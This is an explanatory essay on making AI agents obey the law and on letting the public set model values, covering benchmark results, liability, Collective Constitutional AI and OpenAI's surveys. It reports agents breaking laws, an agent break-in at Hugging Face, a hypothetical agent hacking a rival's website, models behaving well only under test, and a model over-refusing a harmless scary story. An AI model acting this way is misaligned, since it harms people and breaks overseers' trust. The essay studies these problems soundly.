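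Requiring AI systems to follow the law is easier than getting them to do it. OpenAI's Model Spec required compliance with applicable laws in 2025, but the company's agents still broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

### How often current agents obey

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models as agents working for organisations in the European Union. The 600 requests covered data protection, copyright, competition, discrimination, consumer protection and scientific misconduct. None was for anything illegal, but the agent could carry out each one lawfully or unlawfully. In a hypothetical case, a manager might ask an agent to send customer records to a marketing firm, and the agent could include all customers or only those who had consented.

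The agents acted by calling software tools. The researchers compared the settings the agents chose with a list of unlawful settings based on EU legislation. They ran each request ten times and counted a run as unlawful if it contained at least one setting on the list.

| Model | Lawful runs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3% | 46.1–64.5% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 8B | 52.7% | 44.5–60.8% |
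| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.2–58.8% |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 | 45.4% | 37.4–53.4% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 32B | 45.1% | 36.2–54.1% |
| DeepSeek, Chat v3 | 40.6% | 32.3–49.0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 29.0–47.3% |

The best model broke the law in almost 45 per cent of runs. Larger models did not consistently do better. Among Alibaba's three models, the smallest did best. The intervals overlap, so the ranking means little. The researchers wrote 60 requests by hand and used software to vary them, but many of the variations worked badly. In the worst category, the agent called the necessary tool in only about 30 per cent of runs, and the researchers discarded the rest. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

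Lichkovski and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU articles and told it to comply, but its rate of lawful conduct barely changed. Although they tried this on only one model, the result suggests that pasting a statute into the instructions is a weak remedy.

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) covers only American copyright law and tested 11 models, the latest from December 2025. Agents had to choose pictures for a website, a T-shirt or cap, or a presentation to investors. Half of the 200 pictures came from the US National Park Service and were free to use, and the other half came from a commercial photo library. The researchers paired the pictures so that the free ones looked as good as the others, and only a copyright notice in the file's metadata distinguished them. If a task offers equal numbers of each, an agent that picks one without reading the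 notices will infringe copyright about half the time.

Agents chose copyrighted pictures even though every task could be completed lawfully. When the request did not mention copyright, people without legal training chose them about as often. A reminder to respect intellectual property reduced the agents' violations, but they were still substantially more likely than people to choose a copyrighted picture. When the user was in a hurry or said not to worry about licences, the open-weight models committed more violations. Such an agent might also break housing law if a landlord told it not to worry about that law.

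These tests mostly check an agent's final choice, but an agent can reach a lawful result by unlawful steps. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that checks the agent's whole record of work in tasks where success and compliance conflict. Even so, benchmarks need cases with a clear answer, such as a picture with a notice saying it is in the public domain. They are less suited to questions like whether a landlord's reason for rejecting an applicant was genuine, which a housing court may spend days deciding.

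### Where law is a poor guide

The argument for using law is that anyone can read it, courts have worked out its details in real disputes, and voters can get it changed. A law-abiding system would have helped with several of the failures described earlier, including Robodebt's debt notices and the break-in at Hugging Face, because the conduct was already illegal for a person. But TikTok's dieting videos were legal, as is everyday flattery by a chatbot, and the landlord's agent could lawfully advise him to replace an elderly tenant with someone who will pay $50 more.

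Some conduct that is harmless when one person does it becomes harmful when software does it on a large scale. A landlord who looks up what his neighbours charge does little damage, but thousands of agents monitoring one another's prices could push up rents across a city without making the kind of agreement that competition law forbids. Other rules depend on a state of mind. Fraud usually requires an intention to deceive, and lawyers have no settled way to decide whether an agent that called a noisy flat "peaceful" meant to deceive anyone.

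Laws also differ between countries. Suppose a landlord in Berlin uses an American company's agent on a server in Ireland to deal with an applicant in Brazil. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the choice of law could depend on the location of the system, its servers, its developer, its user or the people affected. If the agent always followed the strictest law, the most repressive government involved could set the limits for everyone. If it followed the law of the user's stated location, users could lie about where they were.

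The argument from legitimacy assumes that laws are made democratically. In China, a law-abiding chatbot would have to uphold the values that the government prescribes. Democracies pass unjust laws too. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned system should not comply with laws supporting slavery or genocide, but they worry that a system free to choose which laws to follow would weaken the rule of law. One answer is to give international human rights priority over national law, though someone must still decide when a national law violates them.

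Perfect obedience can be undesirable even when a law is sensible. Legislators write many rules knowing that people will sometimes break them and officials will overlook it. Few people would want a car that refused to exceed the speed limit on the way to hospital. O'Keefe and colleagues report a similar concern about data protection from the workshop, where automated compliance could make rarely enforced rules apply far more often than legislators intended.

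The most workable starting point is probably a short list of serious wrongs that most legal systems prohibit, such as fraud, theft, violence and computer intrusion. This would avoid many conflicts between countries' laws and leave out most trivial offences, but it would also lose much of the detail that makes law attractive as a source of values. Housing law would not be on the list, so the landlord's agent would also need local rules.

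### Who checks and who pays

Kolt and colleagues say that legal alignment is not a substitute for regulating the companies that build and use AI. One reason is that some customers may prefer agents that break the law. A landlord who wants to avoid families, for example, may prefer an agent that quietly screens them out, and a developer whose agent refuses could lose his business. If the landlord expected to pay heavily for discrimination, he would have reason to want the law-abiding agent instead. Demand for law-abiding agents therefore depends partly on how well the state enforces the law against people who use AI agents.

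Outsiders also need a way to check that an agent obeys the law. Kolt and colleagues propose access to the specifications and standing instructions that developers actually use, independent tests before and after release, and certification in high-risk fields. They say the main American and EU rules lack most of these measures. A fixed test would soon become another proxy, because developers could train their models to pass it. Hidden tests and monitoring of real use would be harder to game, and would also help catch a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

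AI systems cannot currently owe legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues want to impose duties on agents directly, without giving them the rights of a person. Hernandez Delgado thinks this is legally possible, since Spain and Britain already let certain investment funds hold separate assets and face penalties although they are not legal persons. A developer might set aside money for each agent, which a court could use to compensate victims.

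The fund could end up capping the developer's liability. If an agent with a $1 million fund caused $100 million of harm, $99 million would go uncompensated unless the victims could also sue the developer or the user. With its liability capped, the developer would have the same weak incentive to prevent harm as a company with few assets. Kolt and colleagues insist that designing a system to obey the law does not absolve its developer or user, which seems right. Evidence of careful training might still count in a developer's favour, as a voluntary audit can under California's SB 813.

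Responsibility should also depend on what the user asked for. A landlord who tells his AI agent to ignore housing law should be held responsible for the discrimination that follows. If he asks only for a tenant by Friday and the agent hacks a rival's website, most of the blame belongs to the developer, who chose how to train and test the agent.

Because damages do little to deter governments, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest certifying AI agents before governments use them. Hernandez Delgado reports that they also propose a rule voiding some official acts by AI agents. Under that rule, a person who received an unlawful debt notice from an AI agent would owe nothing, even if she never appealed. But she would still need someone outside the department to establish that the notice was unlawful and tell her.

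## Letting the public choose a model's values

A law-abiding AI system takes its values from the public only indirectly, through legislators and courts. Two developers have asked people directly, though neither promised to do what the public decided. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a language model on principles that about a thousand Americans had proposed and voted on. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people in 19 countries and used their answers to revise the rules for its models.

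### How a thousand Americans wrote a constitution

In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model is trained on a written constitution, and an AI model judges how well the answers fit the constitution's principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that this is easier for the public to understand and debate than training on the opaque choices of hired raters. Because the principles are in ordinary language, members of the public can also write them.

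*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for letting the public choose a model's values. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 per person.

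The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They did not simply rank these by total votes. Polis sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and here it found two, one almost twice the size of the other. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

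A statement that 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of about 0.723. Because the score multiplies the two shares and neither can be more than 1, every successful statement needed the agreement of at least about 72.3 per cent of each group. The smaller group could therefore block something the larger one wanted.

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The resulting constitution had 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's own, and the two shared about half their ideas. The public placed more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

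The vote left some of the hardest questions out of the constitution. Participants disagreed about whether an AI system should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and about whether it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare, so neither statement got in. A constitution chosen this way is widely acceptable partly because it leaves out what people dispute. Some of the adopted principles are too vague to settle much, such as one that favours the response with "the most good qualities".

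### How the public's model behaved

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. Human raters then compared the models' answers, and the researchers converted the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

| Measure | Public's constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and knowledge test | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test | 85.6% | 85.2% |
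| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
| Bias on nine social dimensions | Lower on all nine | Higher on all nine |

The two models were equally capable. Raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution slightly more harmless, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Its 22-point lead on the usual Elo scale means they would prefer it only about 53 per cent of the time. The bias test checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. Bias about disability fell by a comparatively large amount, which fits the public's principle on accessibility.

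On political questions, neither model favoured conservatives or liberals more than the other did. But the public's model matched every political group's survey answers less closely, by 2 to 3 percentage points, probably because it declined to give an opinion more often. The Americans who wrote its constitution may still have wanted a chatbot that answered this way.

Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had tested how far such models follow any particular principle. The published examples are mixed. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model claimed to have no view. But the public's model also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because one principle favours the "least scary" response, though the people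 who voted for that principle probably didn't want to rule out scary stories. The researchers chose prompts likely to bring out differences, so the examples don't show how common such misreadings are.

### What the researchers decided

The researchers made many of the decisions that shaped the constitution. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because earlier trials without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But far fewer people have recently discussed a technology than have heard of it, so the sample probably included too many people who were enthusiastic or worried about AI.

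The team wrote 21 opening statements for the vote, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They excluded a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because a constitution cannot give a model the means to do that. They set the cut-off for including statements so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They gave every principle equal weight and left the model to resolve conflicts between them. Most of these choices were sensible, but a different cut-off would have produced a different constitution from the same votes. The team published its data so that others could try different choices.

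Participants read in their instructions that they were voting on rules "which we will use to directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior". This was true of the experimental model, but Anthropic had not committed to using the participants' constitution in its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from the research, on respect for disability rights.

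### When a consensus overrides the people affected

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus protects a minority better than a simple majority vote does, but only if the software recognises that minority as a group.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a rule that a chatbot should never discuss doses of medicine. One hundred of them have a chronic illness and rely on such answers, and only 10 per cent of this group agree with the rule. The other 900 rarely ask about doses and think the rule sounds prudent, and 95 per cent of them agree with it.

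| How the votes are counted | Calculation | Does the rule pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 855 + 10 = 865 of 1,000 | Yes |
| Group-aware consensus, with ill voters spread evenly across two groups | 0.865 × 0.865 = 0.75 | Yes |
| Group-aware consensus, with ill voters in a group of their own | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 | No |

Polis groups people by their votes on all the statements. People who share an illness but disagree about everything else will usually be in different groups, so the second row is more realistic than the third. Huang and colleagues also chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy. Auditors face the same value conflict when they need data on ethnicity to detect discrimination.

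One response is to give some votes more weight. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, which draws on the philosopher John Broome, argues that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. A patient who needs to know a safe dose seems to have a stronger claim than a healthy person with a mild preference for caution. But each ill person's vote would have to count more than ten times as much as anyone else's to defeat the rule, and someone would have to choose that weight.

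Another response is to ask people to choose a rule without knowing how it will affect them. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who did not know their own position more often chose principles that put the worst-off first, mainly because they gave more thought to fairness. In the example, a voter who might turn out to be one of the 100 patients would have reason to reconsider. Outside an experiment, though, most people know whether they are ill. It may be simpler to let patients decide the rule about doses, with advice from doctors.

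### OpenAI's survey and its successor

According to OODA Loop, OpenAI's project grew out of grants the company had offered for experiments in a "democratic process" for setting AI rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that asked people to judge answers rather than write principles. About a third of the roughly 1,000 participants lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right answer is debatable, ranked four possible responses and explained the ranking.

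OpenAI then had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80 per cent figure is weak evidence that the public approves of the Model Spec, because participants did not review the document. As OpenAI acknowledges, the model that did the ranking had also been trained on data about human preferences, so its rankings might have matched people's even where following the written rules would have produced different ones.

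OpenAI's researchers, with help from AI models, turned the disagreements into proposed amendments and sent them through internal review. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on principle or because they were impractical. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidelines on political content. Reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. Gaps like this are a good reason not to treat a survey as a binding vote. But OpenAI never took its final proposals back to the participants, and it said it was less likely to change the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules.

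*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a dataset that pairs contested prompts with written criteria for judging the answers. The criteria show why a crowd preferred an answer as well as which one it preferred. Scores based on the criteria predicted rankings outside the data used to build them and detected differences among OpenAI's GPT-5 models. An outside auditor could use such criteria to check a model against what people said they wanted. However, OpenAI has no duty to act on the result, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* accurately describes collective alignment as a "public feedback" mechanism.

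### Can a fair process replace agreement on values?

The philosophical case for these experiments does not require people to agree about morality. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, without first deciding which beliefs are true. He and Geoff Keeling develop this argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), rejecting the idea that a system is aligned if it follows its user's intentions, or if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that such standards give too little guidance across many uses and fail to justify the system's conduct to other people it affects. They therefore propose aligning AI systems with principles produced by a fair process.

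People who disagree about abortion might still agree on how to decide what a chatbot may tell a pregnant teenager. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people will probably find it far easier to agree on norms than on a way of ranking every possible outcome, though it acknowledges that they may not agree even on norms.

LaCroix accepts that a fair process can reduce conflict on the principals axis, but objects that poor proxies, opacity and unequal power remain. The American experiment supports his objection, because "least scary" was a poor proxy for what voters probably wanted, nobody could verify that the model followed its principles, and the people who designed the vote had far more influence than any voter. This does not refute Gabriel and Keeling, who ask which principles a system should follow, not whether training will succeed. But it means a company could not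 offer a fair vote as proof that its model was aligned.

Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, doubt that public input justifies a model's answers to controversial moral questions. One possible justification is that crowds are wise. Under the Condorcet jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to about 2 per cent if each has only a 40 per cent chance. People can check how accurately they label photographs, but they have no agreed way to check their accuracy on euthanasia, so they cannot know whether the majority is likely to be right.

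The other possible justification is political legitimacy. People accept election results they dislike because they accept the procedure. Schuster and Kilov argue that public input alone does not create this kind of legitimacy. Their argument is persuasive for company surveys, because voters can remove a government at the next election, while survey participants cannot remove OpenAI's management or insist on another survey.

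### Participation without power

Critics of participatory projects complain that companies get cheap labour and good publicity while participants get no control, which some call "participation-washing". Writing rules, ranking answers and explaining the rankings all improve a commercial product. Paying participants properly would address the complaint about cheap labour but not the one about control. Amsterdam's welfare recipients influenced which data the city's fraud model used, but could not stop the project. Huang and colleagues warn that their method could distract from the need for public input into a developer's organisational and governance decisions. Neither experiment let people vote against building the chatbot.

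*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) defends participation by arguing that principles are legitimate only if the people they affect have a recognised right to influence them, and that open discussion can bring up considerations a small group would miss. The American experiment gives the second argument some support, since accessibility for disabled people was missing from Anthropic's constitution until the public raised it. The main alternative is to leave the decision to experts on ethics, which Baum and Steingrüber (2025) call an epistocratic approach in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. Experts can spot inconsistencies among principles, but they may not know what it is like to use a chatbot with a screen reader.

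Consultation can therefore be worth having even when it is not binding, but the argument from legitimacy supports it only when participants can affect the outcome. At a minimum, the organiser should publish every serious proposal and explain each rejection. OpenAI partly did this by describing changes it had decided not to make.

### Who takes part in making the rules

Lawmakers also consult the public. The European Commission received 1,215 responses to its 2020 consultation on what became the AI Act: 406 from individuals, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from consumer groups, other non-profits and trade unions, and the rest mostly from researchers and public authorities. The respondents volunteered, so they were less representative than the sample of Americans who voted on Anthropic's experimental constitution, but they were commenting on a law that would bind companies.

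Changes in a law are usually hard to trace to a particular comment, but the duty on public bodies to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights is one of the clearer cases. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not contain it. More than 100 civil society organisations called for such a duty that November, and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations. Industry has had successes too, including the repeal of Colorado's 2024 act after companies complained.

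The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models was drafted through a more elaborate process. Almost 1,000 participants, including developers, academics, civil society groups and rights holders, commented on successive drafts between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Independent experts chaired the working groups and wrote the text. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which gave them more access than most other participants had. Under the AI Act itself, the AI Office may invite developers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society may "support" the process.

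The December 2024 draft of the code listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that developers of the most powerful models had to assess. The March 2025 draft made that assessment optional, and civil society groups objected. The final code requires developers to consider risks to fundamental rights more generally, but discrimination is not one of the four risks they must always assess in detail. Those are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The published drafts do not show whose comments led to the change, so it would be unfair to attribute it to the developers' extra meetings. A public log of comments and replies would have shown who influenced it.

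Technical standards can influence what companies do even more. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that the standard covers. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through committees of experts from national standards bodies. Consumer groups and trade unions can send representatives, but the national bodies hold the votes. The work takes years, and the standards organisations do not pay the experts. A large company can assign an employee to it, while a charity may have to choose between attending meetings and helping its members. The complaint about unpaid work is therefore stronger here than for an hour-long survey. Developers also helped draft China's standard for testing chatbots.

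### What law and participation can give each other

An American federal agency normally has to publish a draft of a regulation, consider public comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency doesn't. Nobody can sue OpenAI for ignoring the responses to its survey, but a legislature could place a similar duty on developers of models used by millions of people, without telling them which values to adopt. It would have to limit the duty to important changes, since a developer may need to fix a dangerous fault the same day.

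Participants also need information that companies and standards bodies prefer not to share freely. In 2024 the EU's highest court ordered the Commission to give two non-profits access to toy safety standards that had been available only for a fee, because such standards form part of EU law. People commenting on a chatbot's rules would similarly need to see test results and examples of its answers. Huang and colleagues think they should have shown participants such examples. Someone who had seen the model refuse to tell a ghost story might have voted differently on "least scary".

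Participation, in turn, can help regulators apply vague legal terms, such as the "reasonable" measures that TikTok must take against risks to well-being. Young people who have recovered from eating disorders could help decide how many dieting videos in a row are too many. A representative sample of the population would contain few of them, and the majority could easily outvote them, as the example of the chronically ill voters shows. Regulators should therefore recruit the people most affected separately, pay them for their time, and publish their recommendations before deciding.
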